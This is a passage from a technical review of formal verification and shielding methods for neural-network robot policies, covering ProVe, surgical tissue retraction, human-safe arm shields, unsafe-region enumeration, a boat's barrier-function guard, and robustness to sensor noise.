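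Plain interval arithmetic gives looser bounds than newer methods, but the boxes are independent, so a graphics processor can handle many at once. On 15 standard properties of aircraft networks, ProVe took about 19 minutes in total, while Neurify, a 2018 verifier with tighter bounds, took about seven hours. One property took up three quarters of Neurify's time. On the other 14, ProVe was about 7.5 times as fast overall, though Neurify was faster on four of the easier ones. Corsi and colleagues do not list running times for the Panda properties.

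### In what sense ProVe is complete

Near the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs, ProVe could halve boxes forever. Corsi and colleagues prevent this with a smallest step, ε, which they set to the lidar's precision for the Turtlebot and to the 2° turn for the arm.

In his thesis, Corsi calls the basic method sound but not complete. He counts it as complete, however, if ε is coarse enough for the program to examine every smallest box, which gives what he calls a "discretized but complete" answer. He also counts it as complete if the network uses only ReLU units and ProVe also splits on the units, as branch and bound does.

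ProVe's discretized answer is weaker than an UNSAT from Marabou. When ProVe halves a range, it leaves a small gap around the midpoint, so the two halves contain every multiple of ε but not every number in between. A violation rate of zero therefore proves the property only for inputs that are multiples of ε. Joint angles that change in fixed steps might meet this condition, but target coordinates can take any value. A designer could avoid this problem by rounding the inputs to multiples of ε before they reach the network.

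Checking every grid point is also infeasible for the arm. If a joint's range were 300°, a 2° step would be 1/150 of it, and a grid that fine over the eight free inputs would have 150⁸, or about 2.6 × 10¹⁷, points. The method is practical only if ProVe can settle most of the volume in large boxes early in the search.

The 2020 version was faster but gave no formal proof. It ran the network on a few points sampled from each box and used the lowest and highest scores in place of computed bounds. Corsi and colleagues called this semi-formal verification. Sampling always underestimates the range of a score. In one test where the true range was about 0.0091 wide, 20 samples gave a width of 0.0063, which was 31 percent too small, while Neurify's formal bound gave 11, more than 1,000 times too large.

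Sampling was attractive because it produced safe rates (the share of the region where the property holds) within 1 percent of Neurify's and was 400 to 726 percent faster. But if the policy violates the property on 1 percent of a box, 20 random points will all miss the fault 82 percent of the time, and the program may then count the whole box as safe. ProVe replaced the samples with true bounds in 2021. The field has since partly returned to sampling with RF-ProVe, but its designers measure its error.

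### Does a low violation rate mean a safe arm?

The violation rate gives equal weight to every input in the region, although a robot meets some inputs far more often than others. Corsi and colleagues nevertheless describe the rate as an upper bound on the probability of failure in operation. They support this with simulations of the pole-balancing task, in which the policy rarely visited the violating inputs during 10,000 episodes.

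The bound can fail for the two-input robot from the first section, whose violating inputs fill 15 percent of the box. In a building where every goal is more than 0.9 away, the robot would choose "forward" whenever its inputs fell within the box, so its failure probability there would be 100 percent. Corsi and colleagues had been more careful in 2020, when they wrote that the rate is usually an upper or a lower bound.

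The best evidence that the rate is predictive comes from the aircraft networks. Corsi and colleagues compared six networks, all of which had earned the maximum reward, on two properties that forbid turning towards a nearby aircraft. They estimated collisions by comparing each network's choices with the correct actions in a set of dangerous situations.

| Violation rate on the two properties | Estimated collisions |
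|---|---|
| about 50% | 14.21% |
| about 40% | 9.34% |
| about 30% | 8.22% |
| about 20% | 5.04% |
| about 10% | 3.71% |
| about 5% | 0.72% |

A network that satisfied all 15 standard properties had an estimated rate of 0.56 percent, so satisfying the two broad properties was nearly as effective as satisfying the full set. The relation is clear, but it partly holds by construction, because the dangerous situations are presumably those in which turning towards the other aircraft is the wrong choice.

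For the Panda, Corsi and colleagues plot the safe rate during training but don't tabulate final values. The safe rate starts high because an untrained arm stays near its starting position, then follows the success rate as the arm learns the task. Late in training, the safe rate drops and becomes unstable while the success rate stays high. They attribute the drop to policies that learn shorter and riskier paths. Choosing the last saved policy, or the one with the best success rate, could therefore mean choosing one of the less safe ones.

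The Turtlebot curves look similar. The robot drove at constant speed, and its policy had 12 inputs (11 lidar beams and the direction of the target) and three turning speeds as outputs. The three properties required the robot to go straight when the way to the target was clear, and never to turn towards a close obstacle on its left or right.

Corsi and colleagues also propose using the list of violating boxes while the arm runs. Before each move, a simple controller would search the list for the current input. Searching the trained policies' lists always took less time than a 2° turn, which takes about 0.01 seconds, but at a violation rate of about 12 percent the search would take about 1.02 seconds. The search seems unnecessary for these properties, though, because the arm has already computed its scores and can check whether the winning action is the one forbidden at the current joint angles.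 A list of unsafe regions is more useful when the run-time check itself takes a lot of computation, as with the shields that researchers have built for navigation.

### Pulling tissue in a simulated operation

Pore, Corsi and colleagues (2021) applied the same method to a surgical task in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction*. In a partial nephrectomy, the surgeon removes a kidney tumour that lies under a layer of fat. One arm has to grasp the fat near the tumour and lift it out of the way. They simulated this with a model of the da Vinci surgical robot and tissue that deforms when pulled.

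The policy receives eight numbers: whether the gripper is open or closed, the three coordinates of the instrument's tip, the three coordinates of its goal, and the distance from the tip to the goal. The goal is the tumour before the grasp, and afterwards it is the place to which the arm should lift the fat. Along each axis, the policy moves the tip 0.5 mm in either direction or keeps it still. Pore and colleagues assume that scans made before the operation give the positions of the tumour and the organs.

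They defined a safe workspace for each phase, and trained one policy with PPO and a penalty of 1 whenever the tip left the workspace or the arm touched an organ. They trained another without the penalty. Eleven properties then forbid the policy from moving the tip past a workspace limit: five while the arm approaches the tumour and six while it lifts the fat. (The approach has no upper limit on the *y* axis because nothing is in the way there.)

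| Workspace limit | Violation rate with penalty | Violation rate without penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Approach, lower *x* (towards the spine) | 24.4% | 91.4% |
| Approach, upper *x* | 0.0% | 7.6% |
| Approach, lower *z* | 9.4% | 61.5% |
| Approach, upper *z* | 0.0% | 29.8% |
| Lifting, lower *x* | 0.0% | 11.3% |
| Lifting, upper *x* | 0.0% | 20.7% |
| Lifting, lower *y* | 0.0% | 75.0% |
| Each of the other four | 0.0% | 0.0% |
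| **Mean of all eleven** | **3.07%** | **27.02%** |

The penalty had little effect on task performance. Pore and colleagues tested lifts from a grid of 25 starting points and measured how much of the tumour a camera could see after each one. The average was 0.41 with the penalty and 0.42 without it.

The safer policy's violations average 3.07 percent across the eleven properties, but they are concentrated in two of them. The worst is in the direction of the spine, where a collision would do serious harm. Pore and colleagues acknowledge that some properties matter more than others and suggest weighting them.

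After 400 rounds of training, half the usual number, the policy trained with the penalty had a mean violation rate of 39.3 percent, worse than the finished policy trained without it. Three other policies were trained with penalties for only some of the limits. They mostly respected those limits, but their violation rates on some of the others reached 100 percent. Pore and colleagues write that these policies never violate the limits they were trained on, but their table has two exceptions, at 14.3 and 1.6 percent.

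The non-zero violation rates are hard to interpret because they are measured over regions that contain impossible inputs. The eighth input, the distance to the goal, follows from the other coordinates, but interval boxes let it vary independently. A box can therefore include inputs that place the instrument exactly at its goal and also far from it. Almost all inputs in such a box are impossible. The 24.4 percent near the spine could consist almost entirely of impossible inputs, or the policy could violate the property on most of the possible ones. The zero rates don't have this problem, because a proof for the whole region also covers the possible inputs.

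In 1,000 simulated episodes, the policy seldom met inputs that break a property, which suggests that real violations were rare. Most of the plotted violating inputs combined a low *y* position with a large distance to the goal, whereas in the episodes these two quantities rose or fell together along a line. Dropping the distance from the inputs, and leaving the network to compute it if needed, would have made the violation rate easier to interpret.

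None of this work was tested on a physical robot. Pore and colleagues planned to move to a real surgical system with synthetic tissue, and to run the formal check during operation so that it could block unsafe actions. Their proofs would then also depend on the organs staying where the scans showed them.

### Why a good grasp is hard to verify

The surgical policy was trained to approach and lift grasped tissue, but none of the eleven properties concerns the grasp. The arm can therefore stay within its proven limits and still grasp the tissue in the wrong place. When it started near where the fat is attached, it grasped the fat there and lifted it to the right position, but exposed almost none of the tumour. Pore and colleagues explain that the reward did not penalize grasping far from the tumour.

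Grasping is hard to verify, starting with the choice of which actions to forbid. At a joint limit, geometry alone determines which turn is wrong, but whether closing the gripper is wrong depends on what happens next, including whether the object slips, tips over or breaks. Verifying this closed-loop property requires equations for contact. Each point where a finger touches the object can stick, slide or separate, and each case has different equations. Four contact points give 3⁴ = 81 combinations at any moment, and the object can switch among them as it moves. Similar branching at the hallway's corners already added substantially to the computation in the racing-car proofs. A grasp also depends on friction and the object's weight distribution, which the robot usually doesn't know before it lifts.

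Policies that take camera images as input are harder to verify. Even a small greyscale image of 84 by 84 pixels gives the network 7,056 inputs, compared with nine for the Panda, which is far too many for a method that splits boxes. The precondition is also hard to write, and faster bounds would not change that. A verifier can check that a decision stays the same when every pixel changes slightly, which covers some sensor noise. But when a mug moves 3 cm to the left, many pixels change a lot, and nobody can write a list of bounds that defines the set of all images showing a mug in that position. The simulated colonoscopy study avoided this problem by using a coarse grid of brightness values, but no comparably simple pattern of brightness identifies a secure grip.

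Engineers can also define a good grasp in signal temporal logic, which Manganaris and colleagues describe. This language expresses requirements on quantities that change over time. For example, a rule could require the object to stay at least 5 cm above the table from one to three seconds after the gripper closes. The logic also measures by how much a run satisfies or breaks the rule. If the object's lowest height in that period is 6 cm, the margin is 1 cm, and if the object falls back to the table, the margin is −5 cm. However, the object's height is neither an input nor an output of the policy, so a verifier that analyzes only the network cannot check this rule.

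Such a rule is still useful for testing. Property-based testing automatically generates many situations and checks a stated property in each. *Property-Based Testing in Simulation for Verifying Robot Action Execution in Tabletop Manipulation* (Sohail, Mitrevski and colleagues, 2021) applies it to robots that handle objects on a table. This is probably the nearest established practice to verifying a grasp, but it proves nothing about situations the generator didn't produce.

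A more limited formal check seems feasible for policies that receive measurements instead of images. If the inputs include the gripper's state, its height and its distance from the intended release point, a designer could require that "open the gripper" never has the highest score while the gripper is closed, more than 10 cm above the table and more than 5 cm from the release point. This requirement has the same form as the Panda's joint limits, and a complete verifier could prove or disprove it for a small ReLU network. Proving it would rule out one way of dropping an object, but not drops caused by a weak grip.

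### Stopping the arm before a person can reach it

A designer can also leave the policy unverified and have a separate component guarantee safety. *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) does this for a six-joint arm mounted on a table where a person works. This component, a shield, ensures that the arm has stopped completely before any contact with the person.

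The policy proposes new joint positions five times a second, up to 0.4 radians (23°) away for each joint. The shield checks the motion 250 times a second, and each check takes 0.5 milliseconds on average on a laptop.

Before each 4-millisecond step, the shield plans the step itself and a braking motion that would follow it and end in a full stop. It then computes two sets:

- the space the arm could sweep through until it stops
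- the space the person could occupy in the same period, given that no joint of the human body moves faster than 2 metres per second

Both sets consist of capsules, which are cylinders with rounded ends, because a computer can quickly check whether two capsules overlap. If the two sets don't overlap, the arm takes the step. Otherwise it carries out the braking motion that the shield verified one step earlier.

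The proof is by induction. The arm starts at rest, which counts as safe. At every later moment, it is either taking a step that can be followed by a verified braking motion or braking along a verified path. Every braking motion ends at rest, so the proof covers any number of steps.

Thumm and Althoff's braking limits show how much room this requires. A joint turning at the maximum 2 radians per second can slow down at 10 radians per second squared and takes 0.025 seconds to reach that deceleration, so it stops in about 0.225 seconds. In that time a person could move 0.45 m, and a point on the arm 0.8 m from the joint would travel another 0.18 m. The arm therefore needs about 0.63 m of clearance, plus an allowance for measurement error. At 0.5 radians per second, the same calculation gives about 0.17 m, so a slower arm can work much closer to people.

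The experiments compared policies trained with and without the shield in simulation, using recorded human movements. When the goal was random, the policy without a shield hit the person in about 20 percent of episodes, while the shielded arm never did so while moving. Both policies reached the goal in about 65 percent of episodes. In about 10 percent of the shielded episodes, the simulated person walked into the stationary arm, which the safety criterion permits. Most of the other shielded episodes that missed the goal ended at the time limit, usually because the person was blocking the way.

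In a second experiment, the shortest path to the goal always led through the person. The unshielded policy still collided in about 25 percent of episodes late in training and never learned to go around the person. The shielded policy learned to, probably because a collision no longer ended the episode before the arm could find another route.

The guarantee does not depend on what the network has learned. The shield prevented dangerous collisions even during the first 5,000 training actions, which the arm chose at random. A designer could retrain the policy every day, or replace it with a far larger one that uses cameras, without redoing the proof, whereas ProVe would have to analyze each new network.

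The two approaches make different assumptions about the physical world.

| Study | What the guarantee covers | What it assumes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corsi and colleagues, Panda | One decision of one network, with a joint at its limit | Accurate joint angles, and inputs that lie on the grid ProVe checked | Collisions, people, reaching the target |
| Pore and colleagues, tissue | One 0.5 mm move at the edge of the workspace, for properties with a zero rate | Organs where the scans placed them, and an accurate tip position | Damage to the tissue, quality of the grasp |
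| Thumm and Althoff, person nearby | The arm is at rest whenever it touches the person | No human joint faster than 2 m/s, body positions known within a fixed error, and an arm that follows its planned path exactly | Completing the task, dropping or crushing objects |

The shield's weakest assumption is probably that it can always locate the person. Thumm and Althoff suggest a motion-capture system, which is practical in a laboratory. Light curtains would also work, but the arm would have to keep a greater distance. An arm also never follows its planned path exactly, and they point to an earlier method that enlarges the arm's capsules to cover the tracking error. Their tests used one recorded movement, a person walking to the table and turning a wrench, with small random changes in position and timing. This limits what the experiments show about task performance, but the theorem covers any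 movement within the speed limit. In 2022 they had not yet tested the system on a physical arm.

Recent changes in robot learning favour this kind of guarantee. In their 2026 survey, Manganaris and colleagues describe a move from networks trained for single tasks to large general-purpose models. In their view, the complexity that makes these models capable also makes it harder for people to be confident enough to use them. Methods that split a network's input region, as ProVe does, depend on the policy having few inputs. A monitor like Thumm and Althoff's checks only planned motions, so it works the same way for a network of any size. But the survey's examples include household and medical assistants, which could also hurt people without the arm hitting them, for example by gripping too hard or spilling hot liquid. To prevent this, a monitor would need its own model of forces and objects,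 which brings back the contact problems that make grasping policies hard to verify.

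## An autonomous boat: locating unsafe inputs and guarding against them

Nearly every policy in the Turtlebot and colonoscopy studies failed some property, and a SAT answer alone does not show how much of the input region violates the property.

A map of the inputs on which a policy fails lets the designer keep the policy and switch on a guard whenever the robot's readings enter a mapped region. Researchers have built such guards for a simulated boat and for smaller navigation tasks. Each guard's guarantee depends largely on how they made the map.

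### From one counterexample to a map

A complete verifier stops at the first input that satisfies the precondition and breaks the requirement. The enumeration problem is to find all of them:

Γ = { *x* : *x* satisfies the precondition, and the policy's output for *x* breaks the requirement }

*Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) introduced this problem. The paper mostly computes the inputs where the property holds, which are the complement of Γ. The related counting problem is to find only the size of Γ, which determines the violation rate.

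*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) describes an exact method built on an ordinary complete verifier. The method runs two queries on each box of inputs, one searching for an unsafe input and one for a safe input. The whole box is unsafe if only the first search succeeds, and safe if only the second does. If both succeed, the method halves the box and repeats the queries on each half.

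One example is the two-input robot from the first section, which wrongly drives forward when the goal is far away. Three splits, each halving one box's range of the goal distance *g*, give four boxes.

| Goal distance | Violating input found? | Safe input found? | Verdict | Share of region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.6 | no | yes | safe | 50% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | no | yes | safe | 25% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | yes | yes | undecided | 12.5% |
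| 0.9 to 1 | yes | no | unsafe | 12.5% |

The violation rate must therefore lie between 12.5 and 25 percent. Further halvings narrow this range towards the true value of 15.1 percent but, as with ProVe, never reduce it to a single number. Marzari and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that inputs have a fixed number of decimal digits, so the halving has to end.

### Why exact maps do not scale

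Counting the violating inputs is harder than finding one. Marzari and colleagues point out that the translation in Katz and colleagues' NP-completeness proof pairs each solution of the true-or-false puzzle with exactly one violating input. A program that counts violating inputs could therefore count the puzzle's solutions, and through the puzzle the solutions of any problem whose solutions are quick to check. This makes the counting task #P-hard. Enumeration is at least as hard, because a full map of the violating inputs also gives their number.

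Even estimating the count to within a fixed factor is intractable in the worst case, because such an estimate would distinguish zero violations from one and so show whether any violation exists.

The exact counter took 3.3 to 3.9 hours on networks with two inputs and two layers of 32 units. On networks of the same size with five inputs, it had not finished after 24 hours, and the Turtlebot policy has nine inputs.

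The approximate counter CountingProVe samples some violating inputs, cuts the input region so that about half of them lie on each side, and keeps one side at random. It repeats this until an exact count is feasible, then scales the count back up. The scaling is designed to make each estimate slightly too low on average, and the program reports the lowest of 350 estimates, which has a below 1 percent chance of being too high. Running the same procedure on the safe inputs gives an upper limit on the violation rate. For one two-input network with a true violation rate of 20.78 percent, CountingProVe returned a range of 19.7 to 22.6 percent after 42 minutes.

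Plain sampling would have done better here. A million random samples give the violation rate to within about 0.1 percentage points, however many inputs the network has. Marzari and colleagues did this in 0.6 seconds on a navigation network with 22 inputs. Estimating the rate therefore takes little computation unless violations are very rare, but locating the violations takes much more.

### Giving up certainty for speed

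Their enumeration method, ε-ProVe, keeps the halving but replaces both verifier queries with sampling. It runs the network on 3,500 random inputs from each box. It labels the box safe if all of them are safe and unsafe if all of them violate the property. Otherwise it halves the box and repeats the test on each half, stopping when the boxes reach a minimum width ε.

If more than 0.5 percent of a box were unsafe, the chance that 3,500 random points would all miss the unsafe part would be less than 0.995³⁵⁰⁰, or about 1 in 40 million. Over 10,000 boxes, the chance of even one such miss is below 0.03 percent. Marzari and colleagues can therefore state with 99.9 percent confidence that at most 0.5 percent of any box labelled safe is unsafe.

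That 0.5 percent can contain real faults. In the two-input robot, only one corner of the box with *g* between 0.8 and 0.85 is unsafe, and it makes up 0.083 percent of the box. All 3,500 points would miss that corner about 5 percent of the time, and ε-ProVe would then label the box safe, whereas a complete verifier would always find the corner.

Marzari and colleagues also prove that ε-ProVe recovers most of the safe region, but only if ε is large enough for the number of inputs. With 22 inputs and a tolerance of 0.5 percent, their condition requires the smallest boxes to span at least 79 percent of every input's range, so the program could not halve any range even once. Coverage therefore has to be measured for navigation networks. On one network, ε-ProVe found 64.7 percent of the region safe in 61 seconds, using 545 boxes, while random sampling estimated that 67.6 percent was safe. On another,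 it labelled the entire region safe in 0.4 seconds, and a formal verifier confirmed this.

*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) refined the idea with RF-ProVe, a method based on random forests, which combine many decision trees grown on random samples. RF-ProVe samples again inside the regions it finds to bound how many safe inputs they contain. In their 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues compare it with ε-ProVe, an exact method, and PREMAP, which computes guaranteed bounds. The table gives their results for VCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance network, and for a network that steers an aircraft back into formation.

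| Network | Method | Share of unsafe inputs found | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | exact | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| VCAS | ε-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| Formation | PREMAP | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| Formation | ε-ProVe | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 s |
| Formation | RF-ProVe | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

Even without sampling, PREMAP is about 500 times as fast as the exact method on VCAS, because it leaves a tenth of the unsafe region unmapped. The part it does map has no error. Sampling speeds up PREMAP by a further factor of 20 to 40.

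A guard that switches on only inside the mapped regions would miss about one unsafe input in ten, which matters far more than an error of 0.06 percent. A designer can avoid this by mapping the safe inputs and treating everything else as unsafe, including every box the program could not classify as safe or unsafe.

### A coastline as a verification property

*Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation* (Marzari, Trotti and colleagues, 2025) uses enumeration to build a guard for a boat that monitors water quality. The boat has a motor on each side. Its policy receives 15 distance readings from all around the boat, the boat's position and orientation, and the distance and direction of the target. It outputs a forward speed and a turning speed.

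They illustrate the properties with a simpler boat that has seven distance readings, *s*₀ to *s*₆, and three actions. The coast is close on the left, and the property forbids turning left:

- *s*₀ lies in [0.1, 0.2], *s*₁ in [0.1, 0.25] and *s*₂ in [0.3, 0.47], so the left-hand beams detect the coast
- *s*₃ to *s*₆ each lie in [0.9, 1], so the other beams find open water
- the score for turning left must be lower than at least one of the other two scores

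This region is far narrower than the Turtlebot's. If all seven readings could take any value between 0 and 1, it would contain about 1 scan in 4 million, while FORWARD COLLISION contains about 1 in 76. A violation here therefore occurs in a particular kind of place, which partly answers the objection that the Turtlebot preconditions were too broad. But a designer needs very many such properties to cover a whole lake.

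Whenever the boat collides during training, Marzari and colleagues record its inputs and the action that led to the collision. After training, they define a small region around each recorded input and a property that forbids the recorded action in that region. They then use ε-ProVe to find the parts of each region where the trained policy violates the property. Removing these parts leaves a safe set for each region, and the union of these sets is the guard's safe set.

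They call this procedure conservative because it may label safe inputs as unsafe, but it is conservative only if undecided boxes also count as unsafe. ε-ProVe labels a box unsafe only when all 3,500 sampled points violate the property, so if the guard excludes only those boxes, it will treat partly unsafe boxes as safe.

### Correcting the policy's speed

The guard's barrier function *h* is the squared distance from the boat to the obstacle minus the square of a required safe distance, so it is negative when the boat is too close. The guard requires α(*h*) plus the rate of change of *h* to be at least zero, where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The boat may approach an obstacle, but it must do so more slowly as *h* nears zero, and at *h* = 0 it may not come any closer.

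Suppose the safe distance is 0.3 m, α(*h*) = *h*, and a vehicle drives at speed *v* straight at an obstacle *r* metres away. Then *h* = *r*² − 0.09, and *h* changes at the rate −2*rv*, so the condition allows speeds up to (*r*² − 0.09) / (2*r*). This is 0.455 m/s at a distance of 1 m, 0.16 m/s at 0.5 m and zero at 0.3 m. If the policy outputs a speed of 0.2 m/s, the guard doesn't change it until the obstacle is 0.56 m away, and then slows the vehicle.

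Solving a small optimization problem at each step gives the smallest change to the policy's two speeds that satisfies the condition. If the policy's choice already satisfies it, the change is zero. A second controller then uses a model of the boat's weight, drag and buoyancy to set the thrust of the two motors so that the boat follows the corrected speeds.

Several details of the published formulas don't fit this account. For example, the condition for the Turtlebot includes the turning speed, as if turning moved the robot sideways. In the equations of motion, turning on the spot does not change the robot's distance to an obstacle, so only the forward speed should appear. Including the turning speed would be right for a point one unit ahead of the robot, but not for the robot itself. An optimizer could therefore satisfy the condition partly by turning while the robot continues to approach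 the obstacle.

The safe distance is also defined oddly, as the larger of a fixed threshold σ and the squared distance from the boat to the centre of an enumerated unsafe area, so it grows as the boat moves away. If an unsafe area is centred on an obstacle and distances are in metres, a boat 2 m away has *h* = 2² − 4² = −12 and is classed as unsafe. The working program presumably does something else, but the barrier function uses the map only through this formula.

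### How the boat behaved

Marzari and colleagues tested the boat only in a simulator, with drift, sensor noise and outside disturbances. They trained policies with ordinary PPO, PPO with a penalty of 0.01 per collision, and a constrained version of PPO that aimed for no collisions. Policies from all three methods still collided at the end of training. The two safety-oriented versions collided less often than ordinary PPO, but they reached the target less often because they sometimes stopped moving, in some cases with no obstacle in sight.

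With the guard, every policy reached the target more often over 100 simulated trajectories and had no collisions. Marzari and colleagues say the guard frees a stuck boat but cannot make up for a policy that hasn't learned to navigate to the target.

The three best constrained policies ran on one physical robot, a Turtlebot3. Without the guard, they reached the target in 72.7 percent of runs and collided in 24.9 percent. With it, they always reached the target and never collided. The averages come from ten trajectories. If there were only ten guarded runs, the guard probably still helped, since a robot that collides a quarter of the time would complete ten runs without a collision only about 6 percent of the time. But the true collision rate with the guard could still be as high as 26 percent.

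The comparison doesn't show what the map contributed. The guard also uses the positions of obstacles the sensors detect, and its safe distance is never less than σ, so it would slow the robot near any visible obstacle even if the map were empty. A fairer test would compare the guard with an ordinary barrier function that uses σ alone.

The formal guarantee for the boat is also weak. ε-ProVe's probability bound covers the policy's decisions only in small regions around recorded collisions. The barrier condition would keep the boat safe for as long as it runs, but only if the boat follows the corrected speeds exactly and its sensors detect every obstacle. A boat with momentum in a current will not follow those speeds exactly. The complete system therefore has neither a proof of safety nor a probability bound, and the evidence for its safety is experimental.

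### Running a shield only where the policy might fail

A shield can guarantee more than the boat's guard can, but checking every action may take a lot of computation. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) uses verification before deployment to find where the robot doesn't need the shield.

The first test used Particle World, a simulated square arena. The agent measures the distance to the nearest obstacle in four directions and knows its own position and the target's. At each step, the policy picks one of the four directions and how far to move. The property is that the agent must never move further than the distance to the obstacle in that direction. Unlike the Turtlebot's collision queries, this property has no precondition about free space, so it covers corners and corridors too.

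Corsi and colleagues trained more than 250 policies and kept the five best. None of the five collided in 100 random trials, but the verifier found a violation in each policy. In later runs without a shield, they had collision rates of 0.21 to 0.62 percent. A shield that checked every action prevented all collisions. It changed only 5 to 11 percent of the actions but made the runs take 31 to 40 times as long.

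Their method has five steps:

1. ε-ProVe divides the input region into boxes that are probably safe and boxes that are not.
2. Marabou, the complete verifier from the Turtlebot study, checks every box that ε-ProVe labelled safe. If it finds a counterexample, the box becomes unsafe.
3. A clustering program merges the unsafe boxes, of which there were about 60,000 in Particle World, into fewer and larger ones. These can take in some safe inputs, which costs time but not safety.
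4. A solver simplifies the description of the merged boxes into a short logical formula.
5. While the robot runs, the shield checks an action only if the current input lies in an unsafe box.

The second step turns a probability bound back into a proof. It took 1.4 to 2.3 hours per policy in Particle World, while the sampling took 4 to 8 minutes. The fourth step did not save time, because checking the simplified formula took slightly longer than checking the boxes, and Corsi and colleagues left that step out of the final comparison.

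The other task was mapless navigation. The robot has the same beam layout as the Turtlebot and can drive and turn at the same time. Its network has two layers of 32 units. The table gives running times as multiples of the time without a shield.

| Task and policy | Time with shield always on | Steps that still needed the shield | Time with guided shield | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle World, 12 | 40.0 | 28.6% | 14.1 | 64.8% |
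| Particle World, 66 | 32.5 | 32.4% | 13.1 | 59.7% |
| Particle World, 239 | 36.3 | 44.5% | 21.5 | 40.7% |
| Particle World, 251 | 31.1 | 37.6% | 13.2 | 57.6% |
| Particle World, 258 | 35.5 | 33.8% | 13.9 | 60.1% |
| Mapless, 104 | 4.8 | 61.7% | 3.6 | 25.1% |
| Mapless, 225 | 4.4 | 53.1% | 3.5 | 20.5% |
| Mapless, 239 | 4.5 | 2.1% | 1.8 | 60.0% |
| Mapless, 243 | 4.5 | 1.3% | 1.6 | 71.1% |
| Mapless, 310 | 4.6 | 3.4% | 1.5 | 67.4% |

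In Particle World, the method avoided 56 to 71 percent of shield calls, 65 percent on average. The shield still ran about four times as often as it changed an action. In mapless navigation, three policies needed almost no shielding, while the other two needed it in more than half of their steps. The five policies differed only in their random seed, so a designer could also use the share of steps that need shielding to choose among trained policies.

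The savings depend on how slow the shield is. Corsi and colleagues gave it 1,000 logical formulas and write that this number affects only the absolute running time, not the relative saving, but their mapless results suggest otherwise. A shield that adds 3.5 units of time per step and runs in 2.1 percent of steps should add about 0.07 units per step on average, but the measured addition for policy 239 was 0.8. Most of the 0.8 is probably time spent checking whether the current input lies in an unsafe box. With a faster shield, this check would take up more of the total, and if the shield were fast enough, the check could take longer than running the shield at every step.

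A faster shield would be easy to build for Particle World, since one line of code could shorten any move that exceeds the measured distance. Thumm and Althoff's shield for a robot arm is a more realistic example, and each check takes only half a millisecond. Verification-guided shielding therefore seems most useful when the safety rule is complicated, the computer is slow and the policy rarely enters an unsafe box.

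The two tasks also end up with different guarantees. In Particle World, the property holds for every input, because Marabou has proved the policy's decisions safe wherever the shield is off and the shield guarantees them everywhere else. Corsi and colleagues skipped the Marabou step for mapless navigation to save time, so that task has only ε-ProVe's probability bound. Up to 0.5 percent of each box labeled safe may contain violations that no shield will catch. Even a complete proof would cover only the specified properties, and would not rule out a collision with an obstacle that stands between two lidar beams.

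### Using violation estimates during training

Designers can also use these estimates during training. Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli (2023), in *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, collected properties from collisions, as in the boat study, and sampled 10,000 inputs to estimate how often the current policy broke them. They subtracted this estimate from the reward. They then checked the finished navigation policies with ProVe on five hand-written properties and added up the five mean violation rates, which they label as percentages. With moving obstacles, their policies totalled 1.66, compared with 1.83 for a penalty based on hand-written properties, 2.03 for constrained PPO and 2.17 for a penalty based on collisions alone. With fixed obstacles, the totals were 1.74, 1.89, 2.22 and 2.58. Their mean violation rate was still above zero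 on every property, and some of the other methods did better on the two properties about turning left and right. The physical Turtlebot3 runs were only qualitative. Marzari, Cicalese and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Online Safety Properties for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add a probability bound on the estimate. The bound makes the training signal more reliable, but it is not a guarantee about the finished policy, which still has to go through a verifier.

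## Robots with noisy sensors: bounding how far a decision can shift

The guards in the previous section compare the robot's current reading with a map of unsafe inputs, so they work only if the reading is accurate. Real sensors always have some error. A verifier can allow for it by checking whether the robot's action could change, or leave a safe range, if the true values lie within a known distance of the reading.

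When a robot's sensors are noisy, the precondition is a small box centred on one reading, and the designer doesn't have to name a forbidden action. The tutorial *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) describes three versions of the problem: computing every output the network could produce in the box, checking whether the top-scoring output stays the same throughout, and searching for the smallest error that changes it.

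Such a check can miss a wrong decision, as the two-input robot from the first section shows. When the obstacle is 0.185 m ahead and the goal 0.8 m away, the forward score is 0.1405 and the turn score 0.15, so the robot correctly turns. An error of just over 0.019 m in both readings can make it drive forward. When the obstacle is at 0.16 m and the goal at 1 m, the forward score is 0.173, so the robot drives at the obstacle. This wrong decision survives any error below 0.1 m in both readings, about five times the error that can change the correct one.

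A robustness certificate proves only that a decision is stable, not that it is safe. Marzari and colleagues point out that robustness and safety can coincide in a single-step check, for example when the box surrounds a reading that shows an obstacle directly ahead and the designer knows that "forward" is wrong there.

When the designer can specify the forbidden action, a collision query can account for sensor error. If the Turtlebot's lidar can be wrong by 0.01, an obstacle at 0.185 may read as 0.195, so the designer extends the front beam's range to 0.195 and loosens the other bounds by the same amount. One UNSAT result then covers the whole region. Checking around a single reading is more useful for a policy that outputs speeds, because no fixed range of speeds is safe everywhere.

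### What an error bound commits the designer to

Using the box assumes that no error exceeds the bound and that errors within it can occur in any combination. Inputs on different scales need different bounds, since an error of 0.01 means different things for a distance and an angle. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) therefore gives each input its own bound, which can be zero for anything the robot knows exactly.

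One suggestion is to take the bounds from the sensor's datasheet. If errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a bound of 2σ contains the true value of a single reading with about 95 percent confidence. With 20 independent lidar beams, the chance that all 20 errors stay within 2σ is about 39 percent. A bound of 3σ raises this to about 95 percent for one scan. But over a drive of 300 decisions, the robot takes 6,000 distance readings, and about 16 of them would have errors larger than 3σ.

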